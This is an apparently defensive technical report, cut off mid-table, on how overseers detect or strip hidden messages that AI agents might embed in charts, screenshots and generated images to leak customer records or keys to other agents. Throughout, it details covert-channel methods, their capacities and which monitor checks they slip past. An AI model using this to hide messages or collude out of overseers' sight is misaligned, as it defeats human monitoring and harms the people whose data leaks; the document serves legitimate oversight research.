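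Counting colours is an easier check on a chart than on a photograph because a chart's background is flat. Away from lettering and edges, a freshly drawn bar chart may contain only a dozen exact colours, so a program can flag a chart that has many more. This test needs no training examples and doesn't depend on the hiding method, but it fails if the chart has colour gradients or someone has saved it as a JPEG.

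A sender who expects the test can hide the message in the edges of letters and bars, which drawing programs smooth with intermediate shades. Nobody would notice if those shades were slightly different. If 5 per cent of the chart's pixels lie on such edges, their lowest bits can still hold about 157,000 bits, or nearly 200 customer records of 100 bytes each. To catch this, the overseer can rerun the agent's plotting code on a trusted machine and compare the two pictures pixel by pixel. If the fonts and the version of the plotting software are the same, any difference is suspicious. The overseer has to read the code first, because code that writes the message into the picture would produce the same picture both times.

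Screenshots are harder to check because a single one can contain photographs, icons, smoothed text and rescaled parts, and the overseer usually can't reproduce the screen exactly. An ordinary icon beside a photograph may have residuals unlike any in a photo collection, which could cause false alarms as easily as missed messages. The practical course is to train a detector on the company's own screenshots, keeping some programs and screen settings out of the training set to test how well the detector works on new ones.

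An overseer can use a script to draw almost unlimited clean charts from invented data, which is an advantage over photographs. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector's false-positive rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean charts without a false alarm. The test should include charts with short messages hidden in the lowest bits, as well as charts made with the methods in SADBench, and at least one method should be kept out of the detector's training. A detector that passes will still miss a message hidden in the plotted values, because a bar that is 1 per cent too tall has normal pixels. Images generated with the message already inside are also a problem, because they have no clean original for comparison.

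## Hidden messages in generated images that have no original

An image generator can produce a picture that already contains a hidden message. The sender doesn't alter an existing picture, so there is no original, or cover image, to compare with the result. As Frants and Agaian point out, detectors work best when they can learn stable differences between cover images and stego images (those carrying a hidden message), and generated pictures weaken that signal. In the worst case, no statistical test of the picture works, and an overseer can only check how the agent made it.

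### Choosing the starting noise

Suppose the reporting agent asks a diffusion model for a picture for the cover of the sales report. The model starts with a grid of random numbers, called a *latent*, and removes noise from it in steps, guided by the prompt. A decoder then turns the grid into a picture. For a 512 × 512 pixel picture, the open model Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a grid of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. A program normally draws the starting numbers from a bell curve, using a single number called the *seed*. The same seed always gives the same starting noise.

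A sender can encode a message in the starting noise that an image model turns into a picture. The receiver runs the model approximately backwards to estimate the noise, then reads the message with a secret key. The message can survive JPEG compression because it shapes the whole scene instead of the lowest bits of the pixels. Some watermarks use the starting noise in a similar way.

### Cachin's definition of security

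In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure how well a message is hidden. Let C(x) be the probability that an innocent sender produces the object x, and S(x) the probability that a sender with a hidden message produces it. The *relative entropy*, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are:

D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ (C(x) / S(x))

The sum covers every possible object. A scheme is perfectly secure if D is zero, which requires every object to be equally likely with and without a message.

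For a simple example, suppose the report's cover always shows either a day scene or a night scene, and an innocent agent produces each half of the time. Another agent uses the scene to send one encrypted bit, with day for 0 and night for 1. Encrypted bits are effectively random, so this agent also produces each scene half of the time:

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.5) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0

Any detector flags day scenes with some probability a and night scenes with some probability b. It therefore flags ½a + ½b of the innocent pictures and the same fraction of those with a message. Because its detection rate always equals its false-positive rate, it does no better than flagging pictures at random, however much computing power or training data it has.

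If a careless sender produces night scenes 75 per cent of the time, D is about 0.21 bits. A detector that flags every night scene then catches 75 per cent of the messages and wrongly flags 50 per cent of innocent pictures. One picture is weak evidence, but in 100 pictures from this sender the overseer would expect about 75 night scenes, compared with about 50 in 100 innocent pictures.

Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between a detector's detection rate and its false-positive rate to √(D × ln 2 / 2), where D is the divergence in bits. If D is 0.0001 bits per picture, the gap is at most 0.6 percentage points for one picture. Divergences add across independent pictures, so the limit rises to 5.9 points for 100 pictures and 59 points for 10,000. If D is exactly zero, the limit stays at zero however many pictures the overseer collects.

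### Perfectly secure schemes

The example was easy because the two scenes were equally common. If innocent covers show a day scene 75 per cent of the time, using day for 0 and night for 1 would produce too many night scenes. The sender can fix this by sometimes using a day scene for 1 too. The table gives the percentage of pictures in each case.

| Encrypted bit | Day scene | Night scene | Total |
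|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The bottom row matches the innocent distribution, so D is zero again. The message is slower, because a night scene always means 1 but a day scene means 0 only two times in three. Each picture therefore carries about 0.31 bits on average.

A table like this is a *coupling*, a joint distribution whose totals match two given distributions. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the encrypted message with the innocent objects. They also proved that the coupling with the lowest entropy, or least overall randomness, conveys the most information. Finding the best coupling exactly takes too much computation for large problems, but an approximate one can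 still match the totals exactly, which keeps it perfectly secure.

They tested their method on the language model GPT-2, a speech generator and a model that generates 32-by-32-pixel images. The measured divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while that of three earlier methods was generally many orders of magnitude larger. They conclude that in Cachin's model "statistical steganalysis carries little value".

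The paper also says that 30 seconds of generated speech could hide 225 kilobytes, a figure that Scientific American's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* repeats. The unit should probably be kilobits. By the paper's figures, the speech has 24,000 samples a second with 0.35 bits of randomness each. Thirty seconds therefore contain about 252,000 bits, or 31.5 kilobytes, and no perfectly secure message can be longer than that.

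### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires the sender to know the exact distribution of innocent objects. Nobody knows that distribution for photographs or human writing, so perfect security long seemed out of reach. A generative model, however, defines its own distribution. Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in digital media, says in the Scientific American article, a reprint from Quanta Magazine, "Everything depends on what will be typical." If a company's agents routinely send generated pictures, the sender only has to imitate the generator, which it can run itself.

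The sender and receiver also need to share a secret key in advance. An attacker who has set up both agents can give them one. This requirement is a bigger obstacle for agents that start with nothing in common, like those that failed to agree on a code in the number-passing test.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge two serious limitations of their method. The sender needs full access to the distribution, and the picture has to reach the receiver unchanged. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover an overseer who alters pictures before delivery. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) accepts that the method is perfectly secure but finds it too slow for the large vocabularies of language models, and notes that some of the recovered bits are wrong.

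Zero divergence also applies only to the objects being compared. If the reporting agent has never included a picture in its reports and then adds ten, the overseer can notice the change even if each picture is statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary generated one.

### A flaw that shows up over many images

Schemes for hiding messages in diffusion-model images often fall short of the theory. *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* (Levecque, Noirault and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2024 scheme that hides 16,384 bits in the starting noise of a Stable Diffusion picture. That is enough for about 20 customer records of 100 bytes, but the receiver gets only about 97.5 per cent of the bits right, so allowing for errors makes the number somewhat smaller. Detectors that work on the finished picture don't find the message.

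The flaw is in the length of the starting noise, which is the square root of the sum of its 16,384 squared values. This length varies slightly around √16,384 = 128 for ordinary noise, but is always exactly 128 with the scheme.

The overseer sees only the picture and must estimate the noise by running the model backwards, which adds errors and hides most of the difference. In a test with 20,000 prompts, the estimated noise lengths averaged 122.5 both with and without a message. Their variance was 5.50 for clean pictures and 4.91 for those with a message.

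A single picture therefore provides almost no evidence of a message, because lengths close to the average are common with or without one. Across many pictures, though, lengths that cluster too tightly around the average are evidence of hidden messages. Levecque and colleagues divide the likelihood of each length without a message by its likelihood with one, then multiply these ratios across the whole batch. The table gives the average of the false-alarm and miss rates in per cent, and guessing would score 50. The number of steps is how many the model takes to make the picture and to run backwards.

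| Steps | One picture | 10 pictures together | 100 pictures together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48.4 | 45.0 | 34.0 |
| 50 | 46.4 | 40.9 | 30.0 |

Even 100 pictures are far too few for a reliable verdict. Based on the two variances, the error for N pictures at 20 steps is roughly Φ(−0.04√N), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula closely matches the measured values. If it also holds for larger N, the overseer would need about 1,700 pictures to reduce the error to 5 per cent. By similar reasoning, the overseer would need about 1,000 at 50 steps.

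These numbers assume that either every picture in the batch has a message or none does. If only one in ten of the agent's pictures has one, the difference in variance shrinks to a tenth, and the test needs about a hundred times as many pictures. The test therefore won't catch a sender who only needs to pass on a single password.

The test also targets only one flaw in one scheme. Levecque and colleagues describe a small change that removes the flaw and leaves their test no better than guessing. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt claims that a scheme is undetectable when its designers have tested only the finished pictures. Levecque and colleagues say that many published schemes have had no security analysis of the starting noise.

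### Asking how the agent made the image

At an ICML 2026 workshop, Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang, in *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, reported that detection ranged from near chance for monitors that saw only pixels to near perfect for those with a reference. A generated picture has no original to serve as a reference, but an overseer can make one by running the generator again with the same inputs. This requires a record of:

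- the exact version of the model and its software
- the prompt and settings, such as picture size and number of steps
- the seed
- the type of graphics card, the number format and how many pictures the server generated at once
- every picture the agent requested, including those it didn't use.

Suppose the agent used starting noise that encodes 16,384 bits and now has to name a seed that produces the same noise. 64-bit seeds can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different noise patterns, but there are 2^16,384 possible messages, so almost certainly no seed produces the noise the agent used. An agent that chooses its seed freely can still convey at most 64 bits through it.

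A trusted program should choose the seed, which removes those 64 bits as well. The agent could still request many pictures and send the one that suits its purpose. Choosing among 1,024 pictures conveys up to 10 bits, and the chosen picture would pass the comparison. The record of unused pictures is meant to expose this selection.

Regeneration also can't catch a message in the prompt. If the agent asks for seven trees because seven means something to the receiver, the second run will also draw seven trees. For a routine report, the overseer can supply the prompt or offer a short list of prompts, though the agent's choice from the list can still convey a few bits.

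*Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) reports that a seed leaves an identifiable trace in the finished picture. An overseer might use this trace to check a claimed seed when exact regeneration isn't possible. This check would be weaker than regeneration, because a sender might keep most of the genuine noise and change the rest.

### Lessons from checking text

Researchers have developed this kind of check further for text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who controls the server that runs a language model and hides the model's own parameters in its replies. Their defence has three steps:

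1. A gateway logs every input and output, along with the seed and the versions of the model and code.
2. A separate, trusted server runs a random sample of the requests again.
3. Security staff investigate any large differences.

In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method left the attacker less than 0.5 per cent of the replies' information capacity and slowed the theft at least 200-fold. It depends on logs that nobody can alter and on a sample that the attacker can't predict. For images, the agent therefore must not keep its own record.

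A random sample works well against bulk leaks. If the overseer regenerates 5 per cent of pictures and an agent sends 100 with hidden messages, the chance of checking at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 per cent. If the agent sends only one, the chance is 5 per cent.

Honest reruns of a language model can differ slightly, so the check has to tolerate small deviations, and an attacker can hide data in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the remaining capacity for hidden data at about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of one). *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found that some attacks sending a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, a 500-token reply carries 15 bits, so an attacker could send a 128-bit encryption key in nine replies. The check therefore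 slows the theft of a whole model but doesn't prevent the theft of a short secret such as a password.

### When a second run gives the same pixels

An image check has the same weakness unless the second picture is identical to the first. The pictures can differ slightly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order in which graphics cards add numbers can depend on the card and on the *batch size*, the number of requests processed together.

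Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, measured the effect on six image generators. When they repeated a run exactly, with the same card and batch, every pixel matched in all six. The results changed when they compared a picture generated alone with one generated in a batch from the same prompt and seed. The table gives some results from tests with 100 prompts. The last column is the average difference per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

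| Model | Number format | Identical pictures | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | 16-bit | All | 0 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | 16-bit | None | 0.13 |
| SDXL | 16-bit | None | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 16-bit | None | 8.9 |
| HiDream-O1 | 8-bit | None | 19.6 |
| Emu3.5 | 16-bit | None | 34.6 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 16-bit | None | 42.9 |

A message that fills the lowest bit of every sample changes about half of the samples by one level, so the average difference is 0.5. In the last five rows, the honest difference is at least 17 times as large, so an overseer who accepts near matches could easily miss the message. FLUX's difference is only 0.13, but a message in a quarter of the samples would cause about the same difference. In a 512 by 512 picture, that message could hold about 196,600 bits, enough for 245 customer records. Comparing the pattern of differences might work better than only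 averaging them, but Conde and colleagues did not test for hidden messages.

Conde and colleagues also ran the same requests on two types of graphics card for four of the models. No picture matched exactly across the two cards, even for HiDream-O1 in 16-bit format, which batching had not affected. The other requests in a batch generally made no difference as long as the batch size stayed the same, so an overseer may be able to fill the batch with dummy requests instead of keeping other users' prompts.

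The simplest arrangement is to generate pictures one at a time on a fixed type of card with fixed software. Ten pictures from Emu3.5 took 431 seconds this way, compared with 128 seconds in batches. The overseer should test the arrangement before relying on it, because Kim, Isozaki and colleagues (2023) found in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reproducibility and Consensus* that identical requests could give different pixels even on the same machine.

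Kim and colleagues dealt with this by comparing *perceptual hashes*, short codes that summarise how a picture looks. They wanted to know whether strangers' computers had done their assigned work, and found that a majority vote among three checkers was over 99.89 per cent reliable for images. This comparison is much too loose for hidden messages, because perceptual hashes are designed to ignore small pixel changes, including those that carry data.

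### Images from an outside service

A company that buys pictures from an outside service usually can't run the model itself, so the provider would have to repeat the run or supply a trustworthy log. *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a test, based on outputs alone, of whether a service uses the model it claims. The model's owner supplies special prompts, and the user compares the resulting pictures. The test can expose a substituted model, but it can't show that a particular picture contains no hidden message.

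The overseer also has to account for edits made after the picture was generated. If the agent crops the picture, shrinks it and saves it as a JPEG before putting it in the report, the overseer has to either repeat those steps on the regenerated copy with the same software, or compare the copy with the unedited picture and then make the edits independently.

An overseer who can regenerate the picture can more simply send out the new copy and discard the agent's. Anything the agent hid in the pixels or the starting noise is discarded too, so the two copies no longer need to match exactly. The new copy needs a quick look, since Conde and colleagues found that a change of batch size could corrupt the digits on a scoreboard. The overseer also has to regenerate every picture instead of a small sample, and a message in the prompt still gets through.

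## Removing hidden content before an image is sent

An overseer who cannot regenerate a picture can make a hidden message unreadable by altering the picture before it is sent. A sanitizer alters every image without deciding which ones contain a message. This avoids the false alarms that make detectors hard to use, but it also changes clean images. The monitor Metere proposed in May 2026 makes small, fixed changes to the colours. Other sanitizers use a neural network to redraw the whole picture.

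### One chart, two routes

Suppose the reporting agent draws the sales chart with its own code. Nobody has vouched for this picture, so Metere's monitor treats it as suspect and cleans it in three ways:

1. It reduces each colour channel from 256 levels to 64, by moving every sample to the nearest of 64 evenly spaced values. A bar with red 31, green 119 and blue 180 becomes 32, 117 and 178. No sample moves by more than 2.
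2. It shifts the picture's average brightness to one of eight steps.
3. If the chart belongs to a batch, it sorts the batch by *hash*, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents.

If an approved plotting program draws the same chart, it attaches a signed statement that gives the file's type, class (such as "chart") and hash. The monitor passes the chart unchanged if the hash matches the file, the class is on a list fixed when the system started, and the signature comes from a trusted key. If the agent alters even one pixel afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the monitor cleans the chart. Signed batches also keep their order, which matters for the pages of a slide deck. If the overseer never sets up a list of trusted keys, the monitor cleans everything.

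A valid signature shows which program produced the chart, but not that its figures are right or that it contains no hidden message. If the plotting program lets the agent insert its own logo or choose exact colours, the agent can hide a message in them and the program will still sign the chart. The overseer therefore has to limit what the agent can pass to the program, for instance by allowing only the regional totals.

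### Measuring what still gets through

To test the monitor, Metere wrote programs that play the sender and the receiver. The sender hides random bits in an image, the monitor cleans it, and the receiver tries to read the bits. If X is a bit sent and Y the bit recovered, the residual capacity is their mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ (p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)))

The sum covers the four combinations of sent and recovered bits, and p(x, y) is how often each combination occurs. The formula gives 1 bit per bit sent for a receiver that is always right, and zero for one that always outputs 0.

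The receiver's accuracy is a less reliable guide. Suppose the sender hides 100 random bits, 53 of them happen to be zeros, and the receiver always outputs 0. Its accuracy is 53 per cent. The usual formula for converting an accuracy a into a capacity, 1 − H(a), where H is the binary entropy, gives about 0.0026 bits per bit sent, although no information got through.

Such small errors matter because an image has so many samples. At an accuracy of 50.6 per cent, the formula gives about 0.0001 bits per sample. Over the 3,145,728 samples of the report's chart, that is about 327 bits, more than a 256-bit encryption key. An overseer couldn't tell from the accuracy alone whether 50.6 per cent reflected a serious leak or luck. Estimates of mutual information also tend to be slightly too high in small samples, so Metere subtracts a standard correction.

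Accuracy can also make a leak look smaller than it is. If a sanitizer skips half the samples, a receiver that reads the skipped samples correctly and guesses the rest is right 75 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, the formula gives 0.19 bits per sample. But a receiver that knows which samples were skipped gets a full bit from each of them, or 0.5 bits per sample on average.

### Results for the lowest bits

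Metere compared many treatments on one image. For each treatment, the table gives the percentage of hidden bits the receiver recovered (guessing would give 50%) and the largest change to any sample.

| Treatment | Message in the lowest bit | Message in the second-lowest bit | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| 128 levels | 50.0 | 100.0 | 1 |
| 128 levels, one random channel per pixel | 83.3 | 100.0 | 1 |
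| 64 levels | 50.6 | 50.0 | 2 |
| 32 levels | 50.8 | 51.3 | 4 |

The default of 64 levels reduced recovery of both kinds of message from 100 per cent to about chance. With 128 levels, a sender could defeat the treatment by using the next higher bit.

The same method works against a reduction to 64 levels. Metere acknowledges that a message hidden in the third-lowest bit can be fully recovered, but accepts this because removing each further bit doubles the largest change to the picture. At one bit per sample, the report's chart could still carry 384 KiB, as much as its lowest bits could hold before cleaning. The zero residual capacity result therefore applies only to the messages tested.

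Even a message in the lowest bit can survive cleaning in some colours. The values 200 and 201 fall on either side of a boundary between two of the 64 levels, so they become 198 and 202. Both of these have a lowest bit of 0, so the measured capacity is zero for a receiver that reads only that bit. But a receiver that reads the whole value can tell the two apart every time. By the data processing inequality, the capacity measured with one receiver is only a lower limit on what the cleaned image still reveals.

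The overseer can fix this by replacing each group of four values with one of them, for example 200 to 203 with 202. The two lowest bits are then the same in every value, and the largest change is still 2.

### Brightness and order

A sender can also signal through an image's average brightness, by making the whole image slightly lighter or darker. Without a defence, this carries about 8 bits per image. Restricting average brightness to eight levels limits it to log₂(8) = 3 bits, so sending a 256-bit key this way would take at least 86 images.

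Sending the key would take nine days at ten unsigned images a day. Changing the key every week would not be often enough, because 70 images can carry up to 210 bits of it and a computer can find the other 46 by trial and error. Changing it every four days would leave at least 136 bits unknown, which is far too many to guess.

Using two brightness steps instead of eight would cut the limit to 1 bit per image. Removing the signal completely would require every picture to have the same average brightness, which would ruin many of them. Metere's monitor can also keep a budget of suspected hidden bits for each recipient and delay or block messages once the sender has used it up.

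The brightness adjustment may be more visible than the colour reduction. Eight equal ranges from 0 to 255 are each about 32 levels wide, so moving an image's average brightness to the middle of its range could shift it by up to 16 levels. Two similar charts on one slide could end up noticeably different. Metere gives no quality figures for this adjustment.

The order of four images can carry log₂(4!) ≈ 4.6 bits. Metere reports that sorting the images by hash reduces this to zero, because nobody can feasibly make a second file with a given hash. But an agent that can make small changes that survive cleaning could still control the order without matching a given hash. For four images, it would need about 24 attempts on average to get the order it wanted. Including a secret key in the hash calculation would prevent this, because the agent couldn't predict the order.

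Sorting also works only on images that are sent together. If the agent sends ten charts in ten separate emails, the monitor has to hold all ten before it can sort them, and the recipients have to wait.

### How far to trust the design

Metere, the paper's only author, works for the company that offers the monitor and tested that company's software. Of the fifteen hiding methods in the tests, ten are for text and only three are for images. The picture in the design comparison was a smooth colour gradient of 128 by 128 pixels with a yellow patch, which is very different from a chart with flat areas and small print. Overseers should repeat the tests on their own company's charts, with receivers that know exactly how the monitor works.

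The exemption for signed files depends on who controls the keys. In Metere's design, a separate program issues a new key pair each time the plotting program starts and keeps the private key where the plotting program can't reach it. It also records who started the job, so every signature can be traced to a responsible person. A hijacked plotting program can still request signatures for bad images until someone restarts it, though frequent restarts shorten that period.

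Metere's text filters can start in an audit mode, which records what they would change without changing it. The image sanitizer has no such mode and alters unsigned images from the first day. A cautious overseer could first test it on copies of outgoing images and ask staff whether the results are good enough to send.

The monitor similarly cleans audio clips by removing frequencies outside human hearing and tones too faint to notice beside the loudest sound. Recovery fell from 100 to 52.7 per cent for ultrasonic messages and from 99.4 to 51.1 per cent for faint tones. Metere makes no general claim about data turned into clearly audible sound, since filtering that range harder would damage speech and music.

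### Redrawing the whole picture

Small colour changes are unlikely to remove messages that a neural network has spread across an image. A sanitizer can instead redraw the picture with a model that has learned what ordinary images look like.

*SUDS* (Robinette, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. For pictures of handwritten digits, it reduced 784 values to 128, which left little room for hidden content. The network was trained only on clean images, so it didn't require information about the hiding method. It removed pictures hidden in three ways, while adding random noise worked against only one of them.

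Robinette and colleagues also used SUDS to protect a model that reads images. They trained a digit classifier on tampered data, so that a hidden digit determined its answer in 93.3 per cent of cases. When SUDS cleaned the images first, that share fell to 0.6 per cent, and accuracy on clean images dropped by less than one percentage point. An overseer could consider cleaning images before a downstream agent reads them.

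SUDS was less successful with colour pictures, which came out blurred. *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (Robinette, Moyer and Johnson, 2023) describes its successor, DM-SUDS, which uses a diffusion model instead. DM-SUDS adds a lot of random noise to the picture, then has the model estimate the noise and remove it. The noise drowns out the hidden message, and the model restores the visible scene.

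An image counted as successfully cleaned if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the picture before hiding, and the recovered secret had a correlation of at most 0.30 with the real one. DM-SUDS met both targets against all three hiding methods, but only just passed against PRIS, a method designed to survive JPEG compression, with scores of 0.96 and 0.30. Too little noise left a secret picture of a boat recognisable, and too much made the visible picture blurry. Fewer than half of the 40 settings tested met both targets.

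The sanitizer that Frants and Agaian presented in December 2025 makes much smaller changes. It adds a little noise and calculates which slight alteration would most disturb the diffusion model's reconstruction. It then makes that alteration and removes the noise. It targets messages hidden in generated images, because the receiver often has to retrace the generator's steps precisely to read them.

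A test used 64 generated images, each with an 8,192-byte message hidden by a method called Pulsar. Adding and removing noise made only 5 of the messages unreadable. When the process also included a targeted alteration, 63 were unreadable.

The next table compares the results. Typical error is the root-mean-square change per sample, out of 255, calculated from the published quality scores. For SUDS and DM-SUDS, it is measured on colour pictures, relative to the image before anything was hidden in it.

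| Sanitizer | Image size | Hidden messages | Typical error | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUDS | 32 × 32 | Removed for all three methods | 19–20 | 0.6 ms |
| DM-SUDS | 32 × 32 | Removed for all three methods | 12–15 | 101 ms |
| DM-SUDS | 128 × 128 | Removed for both methods tested | 9–10 | 1.6–2.2 s |
| Targeted diffusion | 256 × 256 | 63 of 64 unreadable | 1.2 | 83 ms |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 256 × 256 | 57 of 64 unreadable | 1.7 | 1.8 ms |
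| JPEG, quality 70 | 256 × 256 | All 64 unreadable | 3.4 | 1.7 ms |

Ordinary JPEG compression at quality 70 stopped every Pulsar message in one-fiftieth of the time that targeted diffusion took, but with nearly three times the error. If a company can accept that much compression in its pictures, the diffusion sanitizer offers little extra benefit against Pulsar, the only hiding method tested.

Frants and Agaian used an unusual pass mark in this test, counting a message as readable if up to 48 per cent of its bits were wrong, when guessing would get about half wrong. Even without cleaning, about 29 per cent of the bits were wrong on average, so Pulsar was already performing poorly.

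After targeted diffusion, the average error rate was 48.6 per cent. If the errors were independent, about 39 bits of information from the 65,536-bit message would remain. If the test messages contained more of one digit than the other, there might be none left. Measuring mutual information would show how much remained, but the study reports only error rates.

Cleaning time rises quickly with image size. The report's chart has 16 times as many pixels as the images in the Pulsar test. If time grows in proportion to pixel count, targeted diffusion would take about 1.3 seconds per chart, and one graphics card could clean 10,000 charts in 3.7 hours. DM-SUDS would take about two minutes per chart, so cleaning 10,000 would take 12 to 16 machines a full day.

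### Messages built to survive cleaning

A sender who knows what the sanitizer does can prepare for it. Sun and colleagues partly overcame a platform's heavy compression by simulating it while training their hiding method. *No Prompt, No Leaks* (2026) hides secret pictures in generated images and can still recover them after added noise and JPEG compression.

Short messages can be even harder to remove. *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026) describes a hidden mark that a program could read in 481 of 500 images after JPEG compression at quality 50, and in 453 at quality 25. When a diffusion model redrew the images at an aggressive setting, the mark remained readable in 55.4 per cent of them.

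Qiu, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication*, put a compressed copy of the prompt and 92 bits of other data into a generated picture's starting noise, so that a recipient can recover the original picture and check for tampering. For one collection of detailed prompts, the median compressed length was 361 bits, for a total of 453 bits. They report exact recovery after a wide range of distortions. A dishonest sender could use the same space for a 256-bit key.

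Metere's colour reduction changes each sample by at most 2 levels, so it would very probably leave messages like these intact. The overseer would have to regenerate the picture or redraw it much more heavily. Frants and Agaian suggest that varying the models and treatments at random may help. A sender would then have to make the message survive all of them, which usually means hiding less information or changing the picture more.

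### Small print on a chart

None of the three learned sanitizers has been tested on charts. SUDS and DM-SUDS were tested on handwritten digits and small photographs, and Frants and Agaian used a model trained on pictures of churches. Research on image generators suggests that redrawing a chart could damage its labels. *TokBench* (2025) found that the autoencoders in these generators still preserve small text poorly, and that the usual quality scores don't reflect the damage. *VTBench* (2025) found blurred lines, broken shapes and bleeding colours in the output of many models, though the best stayed close to the original.

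The choice of model makes a large difference. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder whose small-text accuracy was 16.93 percentage points higher than FLUX.1-VAE's, an established model. These results apply most directly to sanitizers built on an autoencoder. DM-SUDS and the targeted method work directly on pixels, so they need separate tests.

A sharp label with the wrong number is worse than a blurred one, because the reader has no reason to doubt it. For example, the model might redraw the 3 in "1.3 million" as an 8. The monitor can run OCR before and after cleaning and hold the chart if any number differs. For routine charts, the milder colour reduction is probably better, because it doesn't move the edges of letters.

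A sanitizer that shrinks images can also make a hidden instruction visible, as in the Trail of Bits attack, so the check for instructions has to run on both the original and the cleaned image.

### Medical images

Sun and colleagues mention hiding patient information in medical images as a legitimate use of steganography. In one example from *Joint Lossless Compression and Steganography for Medical Images via Large Language Models* (2025), a hidden message changed only 292 of a scan's 82,928 pixels. A sanitizer can't distinguish such a message from a stolen customer record and would probably destroy both.

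Cleaning may also damage the scan. A PNG with 16 bits per sample can distinguish 65,536 shades of grey, and reducing them to 64 could give the same shade to tissues that a doctor needs to tell apart. A diffusion model might smooth away a small abnormality or add normal-looking texture that wasn't in the original. None of these sanitizers was tested for such errors.

Signing is the better option here. The hospital can approve the scanner's software as a producer, so its images pass unchanged, and clean only pictures that an agent has made or edited. If the agent has to crop a scan, it can have an approved program crop and sign it.

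### Keeping the original as evidence

A sanitizer can stop a leak without anyone learning that an agent attempted it. Robinette and colleagues tested whether SUDS could also detect hidden messages, and found that it couldn't. Its network compressed images with and without hidden messages into nearly the same numbers, so those numbers couldn't be used to tell them apart. Comparing an image before and after sanitizing doesn't show whether it contained a message either, because sanitizing also changes images without one.

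Investigators need the original file, so the monitor should save it before cleaning, together with its hash, the time, the intended recipient and the agent's name. Slow detectors can then examine the stored files without delaying delivery, and staff can search the files again when someone discovers a new hiding method. At one megabyte per chart, saving 10,000 charts a day takes about 10 gigabytes of storage daily.

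The archive is also a risk, because it may contain the data that the sanitizer kept from leaving. The overseer should keep it away from all agents, limit who can open it and delete files after a set period. The archived originals also preserve any watermarks that cleaning may remove from the copies.

### Names and instructions in plain view

A good sanitizer keeps everything people are meant to see, so customer names on a chart's axis or an instruction on a slide will still be legible afterwards. Blurring the text until no model could read it would usually make it useless to people as well. Robinette and colleagues left even the removal of visible watermarks to future work.

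Very faint text is a partial exception, because reducing an image to 64 levels can erase letters that differ from the background by a few levels. But it can also make them clearer, as it does when the letters and background have the values 200 and 201. Letters that differ by five or more levels always survive.

Visible patterns such as QR codes can carry hidden data too, and Metere doubts that detectors can reliably spot them. One QR code can hold the 256-bit key that would take 86 images to send through brightness. The overseer could refuse all unsigned images, but this would block any useful picture that an approved program can't produce. Otherwise the monitor still has to read each cleaned image, compare its contents with what the recipient is allowed to see, and rebuild the file around it to remove hidden metadata.

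## Watermarks and signed provenance records

Cleaning an image can also erase a watermark, which the operator of an image generator adds so that people can later tell where the picture came from. If the reporting agent gets a cover picture for the sales report from Google's Gemini, it will carry Google's watermark. The overseer can't tell from the watermark what the agent has done with the picture since. Google's detector would probably still find the watermark if the cover showed a customer's name, contained an instruction to the planning agent or carried stolen records in its lowest bits.

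### A mark added to the finished picture

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that marks all of Google's AI-generated images. By late 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. One neural network, the encoder, slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture, and a second, the decoder, checks for the change. In training, a program crops, compresses or recolours the pictures before the decoder receives them, so the encoder learns patterns that survive such edits. A limit on the difference between the original and the marked picture keeps the mark hard to see.

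Google adds the mark after generation so that one system can serve all its image models. The mark can also hold a payload, for example to show which customer's system produced the picture. Detection has four steps:

1. The decoder gives the picture one score for the presence of a mark and a separate score for each bit of the payload.
2. The operator compares the presence score with the scores of many pictures known to be unmarked.
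3. If very few of those score as high, the operator declares the picture marked. If the score fits neither group well, the operator can decline to decide.
4. The operator reads the payload only if it is needed.

For the second step, Gowal and colleagues calculate p = (1 + k)/(n + 1), where n is the number of unmarked pictures and k is how many of them score at least as high as the picture being tested. With 9,999 unmarked pictures and four that score as high, p is 5/10,000, or 0.05 per cent. An operator who accepts one false alarm in 1,000 would declare this picture marked.

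The next table shows the percentage of watermarked images that three systems detected after 30 kinds of everyday edit, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. SynthID-O is the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, and the other two systems come from Meta.

| System | Edits of random strength | Strongest edits | Strongest combined edits |
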